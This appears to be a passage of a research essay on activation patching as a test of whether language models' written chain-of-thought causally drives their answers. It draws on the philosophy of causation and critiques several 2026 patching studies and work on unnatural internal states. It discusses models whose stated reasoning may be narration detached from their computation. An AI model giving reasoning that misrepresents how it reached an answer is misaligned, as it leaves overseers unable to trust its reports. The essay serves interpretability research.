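In the toy model, the researcher could fix the problem by changing x and leaving c alone. But a deeper worry would apply even to a patch that carried nothing extra. A model represents a hypotenuse of 17 with certain numbers in its vectors, so changing the represented hypotenuse means changing some of those numbers. If the content and the activation both count as causes of the answer, every intervention on the content also changes a second cause and so seems to be fat-handed.

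Philosophers of biology have been debating the same structure in plants and worms. When something touches a mimosa, its leaves fold. Inside, cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. The folding consists of these events, so they don't come before it and cause it. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for whether something is a working part of a whole in this sense. Researchers must be able to change the whole by intervening on the part, and to change the part by intervening on the whole. With the mimosa, they could intervene on the part by blocking the potassium channels and on the whole by touching the plant.

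*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) argues that an intervention on the whole cannot meet Woodward's conditions. The folding can't change unless something in the cells changes too, so touching the plant affects both. Because a whole doesn't cause its own parts, the touch must reach the cells by a path that bypasses the folding, which M2 forbids. Read strictly, Craver's test would therefore imply that nothing is ever part of a mechanism. A clean intervention on a part is still possible, because a small change in the cells may leave the folding as it was.

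Woodward later amended his conditions to ignore paths that run through whatever makes up the variable, and Dong accepts this exemption. Baumgartner and Gebharter think it solves one problem and creates another, since the folding and the potassium release would now count as causes of each other. They block this by requiring that a cause can at least sometimes change strictly before its effect does. They then treat fat-handedness that nobody can eliminate as evidence of constitution, the relation between a whole and its parts. If researchers keep finding new ways to make the leaves fold, and every one of them also changes something in the cells, the best explanation is that the cellular events make up the folding.

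Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, describes the conflict as one among Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's test, and the view that causation between a whole and its parts makes no sense, but considers it merely apparent. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) agree in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, for a reason directly relevant to patching. Ordinary fat-handedness is a problem because it leaves two independent possible causes. If a treatment changes both diet and exercise, either might explain the weight loss. A whole and its parts aren't independent in this way, because changing one necessarily changes the other.

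They also propose a different reading of the experiments, in which researchers intervene on what sets off the folding rather than on the folding itself. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when something taps its head. The tap is the input, the retreat is the output, and the question is whether a given neuron lies causally between them. To show that it does, they combine three experiments. Silencing the neuron while tapping the worm should disrupt the retreat, stimulating the neuron without a tap should produce one, and tapping the worm should make the neuron fire while the worm retreats. They also require artificially produced activity to be of the same kind and in the same range as the activity that a tap produces. Overstimulation, for example, can kill the neuron, but no amount of brushing the worm with a hair will.

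For written reasoning, the input would be the question and the output the answer. Wiping out a reasoning step should disrupt the answer, patching in a different step should change the answer to match, and the activations recorded at the step should vary with the question.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the new account turns constitution into ordinary causation, when the point was to explain how the two differ. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, similarly argues that the account reduces constitution to causal mediation, and that this removes the incoherence but loses what was distinctive about constitution.

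Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case in which all three experiments succeed and the matching condition holds, although no influence ever passes from the input through the part to the output. The trick is that each experiment takes place under different background conditions. This could easily happen with a language model. Imagine three sorts of prompt:

- On the first sort, the model writes the same step whatever the question's numbers are, but needs it in order to answer. Wiping out the step disrupts the answer.
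- On the second, the model doesn't write the step by itself, but patching it in produces the answer.
- On the third, the question does prompt the step, but the model takes its answer straight from the question.

A researcher who ran one experiment on each sort of prompt and pooled the results would wrongly conclude that the reasoning carries information from the question to the answer, when it does so on none of the prompts. The researcher could avoid this error by running all the experiments on the same prompts and checking whether the question can still affect the answer through the step when the other route is blocked.

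### Cause of the answer, or part of the reasoning

The dispute about constitution isn't over, but P1 doesn't depend on its outcome. Craver and colleagues' distinction is enough to show that the unavoidable overlap between content and activation is harmless. If an answer changes because the model now represents 17, it also changes because certain numbers in a vector are different, and these two explanations don't compete. An intervention on content would be suspect only if it also changed some other content, such as the certainty. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* (2020) calls an intervention that meets this standard "horizontally surgical", meaning that it may affect several levels at once but is surgical within each. A good patch changes the hypotenuse and the numbers that represent it, and nothing else at either level.

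This also affects how researchers should describe their results. The activation at layer 20 can be a cause of the answer, because the model computes it before the answer, the two don't overlap, and a researcher can set one without directly setting the other. But if "reasoning" means the whole process that leads from the question to the answer, the activation is part of the reasoning rather than a cause of it. A researcher who writes that an activation "drives the reasoning, which in turn produces the answer" counts the activation twice, once as a cause of the reasoning and once as part of it.

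Calling an activation part of the reasoning process also takes more evidence than calling it a cause. A successful patch shows that the activation affects the answer. To link the question to the answer, the activation must also respond to the question on the same prompt. Baumgartner and Casini discuss a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals in place. The bicycle wouldn't move properly without the bracket, but the bracket doesn't respond to pedalling, so they deny that it lies causally between the pedalling and the movement. Some activations may be like this. If a vector mainly encodes that the text is a maths problem, removing it will ruin the answer to every problem, even though it carries no information about the particular question.

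The written 13 is a token in the model's input, and it affects the activations at its position. The patch doesn't change the token, so the transcript still contains 13 while the vector represents 17. The experiment therefore tests the content represented at one layer. Its result bears on the written step only if the written number determines that content in ordinary runs. The model might instead recompute the hypotenuse from the legs and ignore the written number, and a patch at layer 20 would give the same result either way. To distinguish these cases, the researcher would have to change the written number and see whether the vector changes with it.

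### What control patches can repair

A control patch can change the vector, since the overlap between content and activation is harmless, but it has to keep everything else the vector might carry the same. In a drug trial, doctors give the comparison group a pill without the active ingredient, so that both groups experience being treated. A placebo patch likewise copies a vector from another run, but one where the step has the same content as in the target run.

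Right triangles offer a convenient pair. Legs of 7 and 24 give a hypotenuse of 25 and a perimeter of 56. Legs of 15 and 20 also give a hypotenuse of 25, but a perimeter of 60. With the first triangle as the target, a researcher can compare the placebo patch with patches that change the hypotenuse:

| Source triangle | Hypotenuse in the patch | Answer if the model uses the hypotenuse | Answer if the model copies the source's result |
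|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 20, 25 (placebo) | 25 | 56 | 60 |
| 8, 15, 17 | 17 | 48 | 40 |
| 9, 40, 41 | 41 | 72 | 90 |

If the placebo patch leaves the answer at 56, copying a vector from another run isn't disruptive in itself, and the source's legs and perimeter haven't affected the result. If the answer changes to 60, the vector contained a partly formed answer. If it changes to something else, the patch has done damage unrelated to the hypotenuse, and a change of answer under the other patches means very little.

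A placebo patch controls only for what it shares with the patch it accompanies. In the toy model, a placebo from a run with a hypotenuse of 13 and a certainty of 0.9 leaves the logit gap at +4, so the researcher would conclude that the hypotenuse caused the flip to 34. Only a placebo with a certainty of 0.2 brings the gap to −3 and reveals the mistake. The placebo therefore has to match the *altered* step in everything but content, and the researcher can arrange this only if they already suspect certainty and have a way to measure it.

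Psychologists encounter this difficulty with manipulation checks, which measure whether an experiment changed its intended variable. *Making inferential leaps* (2022) discusses a review by Chester and Lasko, which found that most manipulations had either no validation or only checks of this kind. Such a check can confirm that the intended variable changed, but not that the others stayed the same. A probe that finds 17 in the patched vector has the same limitation.

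A more direct approach is to change one feature and leave the rest of the vector alone, as in the third row of the toy table. In a real model, the researcher would swap only the direction or subspace that represents the hypotenuse. If they had found the right subspace, they would not need a perfectly matched placebo. But searching for the subspace brings back the measurement problem, because if large hypotenuses tended to go with low certainty in the examples used for the search, the subspace may mix the two. Geiger and colleagues also found, using untrained networks, that a search can succeed even when there is no algorithm to find.

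Some features may not be separable even in principle. Whether a step fits the lines before it depends on what the step says. If a right triangle's legs are 7 and 24, a hypotenuse of 17 is wrong, and a model that checks its work may detect the error however carefully the researcher built the patch. The researcher can hold the model's certainty fixed, but the model is then confident about a number that contradicts its own working, a state it may never reach without intervention.

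Predicting the exact answer in advance gives the strongest protection. Low certainty could easily make 56 less likely, but it's hard to see how it could produce 48 when the patched hypotenuse is 17 and 72 when it is 41. These answers also aren't copied from the source runs, which would give 40 and 90. The toy model matched the prediction only because it had two possible answers, so any flip produced the predicted one. With open answers and a range of hypotenuses, such a lucky match is very unlikely. Using several source runs for each hypotenuse would also guard against the cholesterol problem, since every vector that represents 17 should lead to 48 if the hypotenuse is a well-chosen variable.

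Even so, a successful exact prediction shows only that information about the hypotenuse reached the answer. Damage from the rest of the vector can still lower the success rate, so if the model gives the predicted answer in 40 percent of runs, the other 60 percent could come from side effects of the patch or from a real lack of dependence. Many reasoning steps also don't allow such predictions. When a model writes that a contract clause is ambiguous, or that a user seems upset, no calculation determines what it should conclude if the step had said otherwise. The researcher can then measure only a yes-or-no outcome or a shift in probability, and has to rely on placebo patches that match only the side effects somebody has thought of.

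## Two patching tests of written reasoning that disagree

In 2026, two studies patched the reasoning of the same model, Qwen3-4B, and got opposite results. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues subtracted the effect of a control patch and got a score of 0.0000 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the model's answers don't depend on the reasoning at all. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane predicted the exact answer that each patch should produce, and the model gave that answer 76.9 percent of the time. The tests also rank models differently, with Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from the same family, scoring above Qwen3-4B on the control-based test and below it on the prediction test.

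### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues overwrite the activations at the reasoning positions, one layer at a time, with activations from a bare prompt that has no reasoning. They measure the damage as a drop in the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of the reference answer. For the control, they patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning and average the drop over several draws. A drop counts as zero if the patch makes the answer more likely. With R for the drop from patching the reasoning and C for the control drop, the CoT Mediation Index (CMI) at that layer is

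CMI = max(0, R − C) / (R + C)

They set the index to 0 if R + C is below 0.0001 and never divide by less than 0.001, so that tiny fluctuations don't produce high scores.

Suppose the unpatched model gives the answer a log-probability of −0.5, or about 61 percent. Patching the reasoning lowers this to −1.4 (25 percent), and the control patch lowers it to −0.8 (45 percent). Then R is 0.9, C is 0.3, and the index is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. If the control patch had also lowered it to −1.4, the index would be 0, even though patching the reasoning did as much damage as before. The index depends only on the ratio of the two drops, so drops of 0.0009 and 0.0003 also give 0.5, although neither would noticeably affect the answer. The index therefore measures how specific the damage is to the reasoning positions, not how much the answer depends on them.

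The main experiment covered 11 models and the first 20 questions in a copy of StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Averaged over layers and questions, the index ranged from 0.1230 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct to 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.0555 and Qwen3-8B 0.0014. The published results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, so one row is probably a copying mistake. That doesn't affect the Qwen3-4B result, but it is a reason for caution when comparing models.

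It is odd that none of the 720 index values for Qwen3-4B (36 layers for each of 20 questions) was above zero. Even if the reasoning had no special role, patching it should sometimes do slightly more damage than the control patch by chance. A result this uniform suggests that either the control patch always did at least as much damage, or both patches did almost nothing.

The prompts make both explanations plausible. The reasoning in the full prompt consisted of facts and sub-questions supplied with the dataset, not text written by Qwen3-4B, and was followed by "Let's think step by step." and the answer line. The bare prompt had only the question and the answer line, and the patch copied activations between positions with the same number. If the question takes up 15 tokens, the supplied material 150 and the answer line 4, the bare run has only 19 positions. It can therefore provide activations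 for just 4 of the 150 reasoning positions, unless the software fills the others in some other way. Those 4 come from the answer line, which already includes the reference answer. Copying them could make the answer more likely, and the index would record this as no effect.

The control is also poorly matched. If the supplied material counts as the reasoning, the only positions left for the control are in the question and the answer line. Both prompts begin with the same question, and a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so patching the question changes nothing. The model predicts the answer at the answer line, and patching there can easily do more damage than patching an earlier fact. Subtracting the effect of patching a random control position can therefore hide a real effect of the reasoning.

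Results on two other datasets also suggest that the prompts affected the scores. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, 17 of 20 values were zero and the highest was 0.0092. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call this a "near-total bypass regime", but the prompts contained only the sentence "Let's think step by step." and no steps for the model to bypass. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the prompts included a worked solution. DialoGPT-large, an older chatbot model, averaged about 0.37 on these, compared with 0.0137 on StrategyQA. Part of the difference could come from copying, since a worked solution normally ends with the answer.

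A positive index supports claim 1, that something at the reasoning positions affects the answer, but only for text that somebody else supplied. An index of zero is weak evidence against the claim, for the reasons above and because the model may have moved the information elsewhere in earlier layers, as the paper acknowledges.

### A patch with one predicted answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested reasoning that the model had written itself. Their problems consist of facts about invented words, all in the form "The r of X is Y", and the model has to follow a chain of two to six facts. In a two-step example with made-up names, Tavo's mentor is Belk, Belk's rival is Grum, and the question asks for the rival of Tavo's mentor. The model writes "Belk" as step 1 and "Grum" as step 2, then answers "Grum". The prompt also includes other facts, such as that Sorn's rival is Plic.

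1. Change one fact in the prompt, so that Tavo's mentor is Sorn, and run the model. It now writes "Sorn" as step 1.
2. Store the activations at "Sorn" for one layer.
3. Return to the original prompt and run the model up to the end of "Belk", overwriting the activations there with the stored ones.
4. Let the model continue, and count the patch as a success only if it answers "Plic".

An answer of "Grum" means that the patch had no effect. Any other name counts as disruption, which stayed at or below 19 percent for patches to the steps. Qwen3-4B solved 224 of the 250 problems in the required format, and the researchers patched the steps of these runs one at a time. Patches at layer 8 gave these results, with the rate for text edits on the same problems added for comparison:

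| Intervention | Share of predicted answers |
|---|---|
| Patch the stated step | 76.9% |
| Patch the same activations into a random position elsewhere | 11.3% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |

The 83 percent is a ceiling because the model has to get its answer from the facts in the prompt. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane write that patching the steps reaches about 96 percent of that ceiling, but 76.9 divided by 83 is about 93 percent. Their best reported result, 78.3 percent at layer 4, is about 94 percent of the ceiling. The mistake is small and doesn't change the conclusion.

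This is good evidence for claim 2 on these problems, because general damage wouldn't so often lead to one particular invented name. The 11.3 percent for random positions shows the model can sometimes pick up the new name from the wrong place, but this is far too rare to explain the main result.

The run that supplies the patch also ends in "Plic", so the copied activations might carry a partly formed answer, and the test can't distinguish this from a model that reads "Sorn" and looks up the rival. The researchers could separate the two by also changing the source prompt so that Sorn's rival is Keff. A model that used the step would still answer "Plic", while one that copied the source's result would answer "Keff". Copying seems unlikely to explain most of the successes, because the patches worked best in early layers, where the activations probably reflect the name more than any conclusion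 drawn from it.

Claim 3 also depends on premises P2 (about the model's normal mechanism) and P3 (about the rest of the system), which this experiment doesn't test.

### Why the scores needn't conflict

Qwen3-4B could ignore the facts supplied for a StrategyQA question about Aristotle and still rely on the steps it writes in the lookup task about Tavo. It can answer many StrategyQA questions from what it learned in training, so it may not need the supplied facts. Training doesn't give it the answers about invented names, and a chain of six facts is hard to follow without writing anything down. A high score on the lookup task and a low one on StrategyQA would fit the earlier finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it.

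The two measures could disagree even on the same problems. Suppose patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability of "Grum" by 3, and a control patch that happens to hit the answer line also lowers it by 3. The index would then be 0, but patching "Sorn" into the first step could still produce "Plic" every time. The prediction test would work badly on StrategyQA because any flip between "yes" and "no" would count as a success.

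The 0.0000 is weak evidence that Qwen3-4B ignores its reasoning. The 76.9 percent deserves much more weight, but it comes from a task where writing down the steps is unusually useful. The reversed ranking of the two Qwen models is harder to explain, but with only 20 questions and such an uneven control, the index is a poor basis for ranking them.

### Do text edits overstate dependence?

Most earlier tests of faithfulness edited the text and checked whether the answer changed. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also did this, by replacing the name in a step and letting the model continue. The edit produced the predicted answer in 88.2 percent of cases, 11.4 percentage points more than the patch on matched items. In 111 cases only the edit worked, and in 14 only the patch did. They conclude that text edits overstate causal faithfulness and that developers should treat the results as upper bounds. They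 argue that after an edit, the model may simply be re-reading a transcript that has become inconsistent.

But re-reading the transcript is one way of depending on it. If the model answers "Plic" because it read "Sorn" in the text, its answer depends on the step's content, as claim 2 says. Claim 3 could still be false, but a patch wouldn't settle that either.

The two interventions differ mostly in which layers they change. An edit changes the name in every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves "Belk" readable in the layers below. Part of the old name sometimes survives in the upper layers too, because the patch covers fewer tokens when the two names differ in length. The model might also have worked out "Grum" internally before writing anything, but it would have done so in both experiments, so that alone can't explain why the edit succeeds where the patch fails. More likely, the original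 step is still partly readable after the patch. If so, the 11 points come from dependence on the written step that the patch missed.

The supposed ceiling supports this reading. The names are invented, so the model can learn the underlying fact only from the prompt, yet patching that fact changed the answer as predicted only 83 percent of the time. Some of the failures may be mistakes in the steps the model then had to write. The rest would be cases where the answer depended on the fact but the patch didn't show it. The text edits scored 88.2 percent, which is above the supposed ceiling.

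Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also found that the gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for two-step problems and 6.6 for six-step ones. They see this as a warning that edits mislead most where the reasoning looks most fluent. A simpler explanation may be that the gap comes entirely from the last step, where the model only has to repeat a name. If edits beat patches by 40 points at that step and by nothing at the others, the average gap would be 20 points for two-step chains and 6.7 for six-step chains, almost exactly as reported. A surviving copy of the old name should also matter most when the model is repeating a name. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't break the results down by position in the chain, but it would be easy to check with the paper's data.

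A reverse experiment could test the explanation more directly. The researcher would edit the text to "Sorn" and then restore the original "Belk" activations at layer 8. If the model still answered "Plic", it must have got the new name from the layers below the patch.

Text edits are still an imperfect test, because a model may react to a line it would never have written. Some researchers therefore have the model generate the alternative text itself.

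### The smaller model's decline

Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer in 54.8 percent of patches at its best middle layer and in 67.6 percent of text edits. The paper puts the gap at 9.9 points, although these figures differ by 12.8. Qwen3-1.7B's patching success rate fell from 68.4 percent on two-step problems to 29.7 percent on six-step ones, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75 and 79 percent throughout. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this as a weaker model's reasoning turning into narration when problems get harder.

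The model may instead have started from the new step and made a mistake later in the chain. After a patch at the first of six steps, it has to look up five more names correctly, and Qwen3-1.7B produced a correct, well-formatted run on only 120 of the 250 original problems. Text edits were also much less successful on long chains. Their success rate stayed 9 to 19 points above that of the patches, so on six-step problems they produced the predicted answer less than half the time, even though the new name was in the text. A fairer comparison would include only patches whose source run, with the changed fact in the prompt, ended in the right answer. Until somebody makes that comparison, the decline is weak evidence against claim 2 for the smaller model.

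### Moving reasoning into a run that has none

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied activations from written reasoning into runs where the model answers immediately. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 percent of the problems with written reasoning, but only 8.7 percent when told to give just the final number. For each patch, the researchers copied the activation at a single token of the reasoning into the last position of the direct-answer prompt and let the model continue. At least one such patch led to the right answer for 99.5 percent of the problems with Llama and 99.7 percent with Qwen 2.5 7B.

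"At least one" matters because Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token of the reasoning at about half of the layers. In a sample of 100 problems, roughly 65,000 patches succeeded, or 650 per problem. The average success rate was much lower, between 18 and 35 percent depending on the model and layer. When they replaced the activations behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7 percent of the patches still led to the right answer. So the content of the activation matters, but a fair number of successes don't require it.

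Many patches seem to work by getting the model to start reasoning again. When Llama wrote a full derivation after a patch, despite the instruction not to show any steps, it was right 62.5 percent of the time. When it gave only a final answer, it was right 10.8 percent of the time, barely more often than without a patch. In one example, the original reasoning miscalculated the number of pears and reached a total of 229 pieces of fruit. Copying the activation at the word "find" led the model to write a new calculation, which correctly gave 490.

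This also explains why verbs worked better than numbers as a source, and early reasoning tokens better than later ones. An early verb is a good place to resume a derivation, while a number mostly led the model to output another number. The experiment shows that reasoning activations can help a model reach the right answer, but it doesn't directly support any of the five claims, because the researchers never changed the reasoning in the run that contained it.

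Dura and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 simple word problems, copying the outputs of several attention heads at once from a run with reasoning into a run that answered directly. Patching one head at a time had little effect, so they ranked the heads by how close each one brought the direct-answer run to the run with reasoning, and patched the best ones together. They measured the distance between the two runs' next-token predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.69 for completely different ones. The patch reduced the divergence from 0.3865 to 0.2415, but it recovered only about 18 percent of the difference in how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to its closest rival.

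Activations from a different problem, about other people and other numbers, lowered the divergence to 0.2594, a reduction 88 percent as large. Most of the improvement therefore can't come from the content of this problem's steps. The activations may convey something more general, such as that a numerical result should come next. Dura and colleagues similarly conclude that the heads support reasoning in general.

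Switching off the selected heads while the model wrote its reasoning reduced accuracy from 65.63 percent to 0, while switching off an equal number of random heads reduced it to 37.5 percent. This supports claim 1, since the answer depends on what the selected heads do at the reasoning positions. But switching them off also reduced accuracy on bare equations such as "14 + 312 =", from 34.38 to 9.38 percent, so their role is not limited to written reasoning. The result for the other problem's activations is a further reason not to treat the study as evidence for claim 2.

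### Line breaks, and explanations written afterwards

Line breaks can affect a model's output even though they have no content, like the rows of dots in Pfau and colleagues' experiments. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared prompts with and without a suggested answer, and swapped activations between the two runs at selected sets of tokens. One set was filler in the response, meaning spaces and line breaks in a Gemma model, and line breaks and punctuation in a DeepSeek model. Patching the selected sets moved the output towards that of the other run 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. This supports claim 1, although a reader couldn't tell from a line break that it carried information about the suggestion.

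Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used activation patching to test explanations that a model gives after its answer. They replaced a few words in the question so that the correct answer changed, then restored the original activations one position and layer at a time. This mapped where restoring an activation made the original answer more likely. They made a second map for the explanation and scored the similarity of the two maps on a scale from −1 to 1. They replaced words instead of adding random noise to the input because, with noise, the model gave both answers about the same probability.

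The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 scored higher than the base version in all nine comparisons, which covered three model sizes and three sets of questions. Yeo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning tends to make explanations more faithful. However, they gave the base versions three worked examples in the prompt and the instruction-tuned versions none, which might account for some of the difference.

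Their score doesn't bear on claims 1 to 3, because an explanation written after the answer can't have helped produce it. It is closer to testing claim 5, that the text describes the computation correctly, but similar maps are weak evidence for that. The answer and the explanation may depend on the same words in the question, at the same layers, even though the explanation gives a false account of how the model used them.

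## Internal states that never arise naturally

When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane copied the activations for "Sorn" over those for "Belk", they put Qwen3-4B in an unnatural state, meaning an internal state, or a combination of states, that the model doesn't reach on ordinary inputs. The prompt still gave Belk as Tavo's mentor and the transcript still read "Belk", but the upper layers at that position held information about Sorn. The model then usually named Sorn's rival, as predicted. P2 is the claim that it did so with the mechanism it uses in natural runs. This is hard to be sure of, because the model's behavior on ordinary inputs isn't direct evidence of how it will process an unnatural state.

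### Whether an intervention has to be possible

Judea Pearl defines an intervention as replacing a variable's equation with a constant, whether or not anything could bring this change about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a setting intervention and contrasts it with possibility-constrained accounts, on which X causes Y only if a possible intervention on X would change Y.

The moon's gravity, for example, causes the tides. On the setting view, we can imagine a different gravitational pull and calculate the new tides. But there may be no physical process that changes only the pull. A massive object that shifted the moon would also pull on the oceans directly, which violates M2. If "possible" meant physically possible, we might have to deny that the moon causes the tides. Woodward therefore counts an intervention as possible if we can use a well-grounded theory to describe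 it coherently and predict what would happen, as we can with Newton's theory for the moon.

Even this weaker requirement excludes some cases. A variable could take the values "lizard", "kitten" and "raven", but nobody has a coherent idea of what it would mean to turn a raven into a kitten. On the setting view, we can still write an equation in which being a kitten causes warm-bloodedness. People who are suspicious of such equations prefer to talk about causes that somebody could manipulate, such as the genes and biochemical pathways behind a raven's colour.

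Software can set a language model's activations to any values, and the network's equations determine what follows. A patch is therefore possible both physically and in Woodward's sense, however bizarre the resulting state. This holds even if the patch makes the model represent a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 as having a hypotenuse of 17. No coherent intervention could produce such a triangle, but the patch changes only what the model represents, and a model can represent something false.

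Both views therefore allow the patches that make P2 doubtful. To exclude those patches, an account would have to require that the model could reach the patched state through its own processing.

### Surgery on a mind

A similar problem arises in psychology. In *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, Campbell extends the interventionist account of causation to the mind and asks how reasons can be causes, but he thinks the account needs amending first. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, traces Campbell's worry to the requirement that interventions be surgical, because a surgical intervention on a psychological state would suspend the mind's normal working.

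Suppose a neuroscientist could implant in someone an intention to go for a walk. M1 requires the implant to override the intention's usual causes, so the weather and the person's sore knee no longer influence it. If the person then goes out, we learn what an implanted intention does, but we wanted to know what intentions do when people form them for reasons.

One possible answer is that the implant separates the intention only from its causes. The intention's usual effects can still follow, and those are what the experiment tests. This works as long as implanted and ordinary intentions lead to action in the same way. But people often check an intention against their reasons before acting on it. Someone who suddenly wants to walk on a sore knee may hesitate, or invent a reason to do it. In that case, the experiment shows how people deal with an intention that makes no sense to them.

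A gentler experiment would give the person a reason to go out, such as news that a friend is in the park. The person's mind would keep working normally, but the researcher would no longer fully control the intention, and the news might affect behaviour in other ways. The Encyclopedia's example of such a soft intervention is a study that gives people random amounts of income on top of what they already earn. The equivalent for a language model is to change the question so that the model writes 17 by itself. Every state is then natural, but the legs have changed along with the hypotenuse, and the model could be computing the new answer from the legs.

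### What the network would do and what it does

After the triangle patch, a researcher might make either of these claims:

- If the vector at this position were the one for 17, and the rest of the run stayed the same, the model would answer 34.
- In the ordinary run, the model answered 30 because it had written 13.

A patch shows what the network outputs on a particular run when its activations are set to a given vector. This holds even if the vector would never arise naturally, because the researcher observes the output directly. For some purposes this is enough. An engineer who wants to change a model's activations to stop it from giving dangerous instructions only needs to know that the change works and keeps working on other prompts.

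The second is claim 3 from the list of five. It also involves an imagined change to the step, so the patched run has to differ from the ordinary one somewhere, and producing a state that didn't occur isn't enough reason to reject a patch. P2 depends on whether the model handles the changed state with the same machinery it used in the ordinary run.

Grant and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers usually assume, often without testing, that their interventions create realistic states. Their example is experiments that multiply the strength of an internal feature by up to 15.

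### How a swap can leave the natural range

Even a modest intervention can produce an unnatural state. In Grant and colleagues' simplest case, each activation consists of two numbers, so it is a point on a plane. Suppose that all natural activations for one class of input lie in a disc of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, since they lie on the edge. Now take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), and its distance from the centre is

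√(1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

The patched point lies well outside the disc, although each of its coordinates came from a natural activation.

As with the disc, some swap lands outside any convex region that isn't a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, or a box in higher dimensions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Swapping can combine any first coordinate that occurs in the region with any second coordinate that occurs there. If no swap leaves the region, it must therefore contain every such combination, and the only convex regions that do are these rectangles and boxes.

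This proves only that some swaps produce points outside the region, and such swaps may be rare. If the natural points filled the disc evenly, fewer than one in ten random swaps would produce a point outside it. How often real interventions produce unnatural states has to be measured.

### Measuring the departure

Grant and colleagues examined three common methods, the first of which was mean-difference patching, a form of steering. They repeated an earlier experiment on how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity, using 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each changed activation, they had a natural one it was meant to imitate.

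They also tested a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features from a large learned set and rebuilds it. The rebuilt version only approximates the original, so putting it back into the model is itself an intervention. They compared 2,000 rebuilt activations from layer 25 of the same Llama model with natural ones. Third, they tested a variant of DAS, the search for a subspace whose contents researchers can swap, using 1,000 activations from a 7-billion-parameter model.

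Their main measure was the earth mover's distance. If each set of activations were a pile of earth, this would be the average distance the earth had to move to turn one pile into the other. Two samples of natural activations also differ a little, so Grant and colleagues used the distance between natural sets as a baseline. For all three methods, the distance between the altered and natural activations exceeded this baseline. Such interventions still often produce the expected behaviour with high accuracy, so a correct prediction is not evidence that the state was natural.

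The distance shows that the patched activations differ from natural ones as a group, but not whether the difference affects anything the researcher cares about. Grant and colleagues say that their measurements don't invalidate the methods. A large change may have no effect if it lies in a direction that later layers don't use, and even a small change may push an otherwise inactive unit over its threshold.

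### Divergence that later layers ignore

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the claim being tested. Suppose the next layer uses two numbers in the activation only by adding them. A natural activation contains 3 and 4, so the layer computes 7. If an intervention changes them to 5 and 2, the layer still computes 7, even if no natural activation contains that pair.

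In general, if the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, a change v makes no difference as long as Wv = 0, because

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The null space of W consists of the changes that satisfy this condition. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to the rest of the network. A change belongs to the *behavioural* null space for a given set of states if adding it to each of those states leaves the output the same.

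They also describe a case in which later layers use only the sign of a number. Suppose one coordinate stores the length of the hypotenuse and another is positive whenever the triangle has a right angle. In natural runs, the second coordinate might be around 2 for short hypotenuses and around 5 for long ones. Swapping it between a short-hypotenuse run and a long-hypotenuse run could combine a long hypotenuse with a 2, which never happens naturally. The model's answer wouldn't change, because the second coordinate would still be positive.

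### Hidden pathways

Divergence from natural activations is pernicious when it undermines the claim that an intervention is meant to support. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which an intervention gives the expected result through a unit that outputs 0 on all natural inputs. Each activation in this network is a list of four numbers, which three units process. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the four numbers and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network classifies the input as A if the three outputs add up to more than 0, and as B otherwise.

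There are two natural activations for each class. The A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the average B from the average A gives the difference vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to a B activation should turn it into an A, and in both cases it does:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
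| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Unit 3 adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive. The result is never positive for natural activations. For the first altered B, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the classification changes only because of this output. Someone who recorded only the classes would see a perfect success rate and might conclude that they had found how the network recognises an A.

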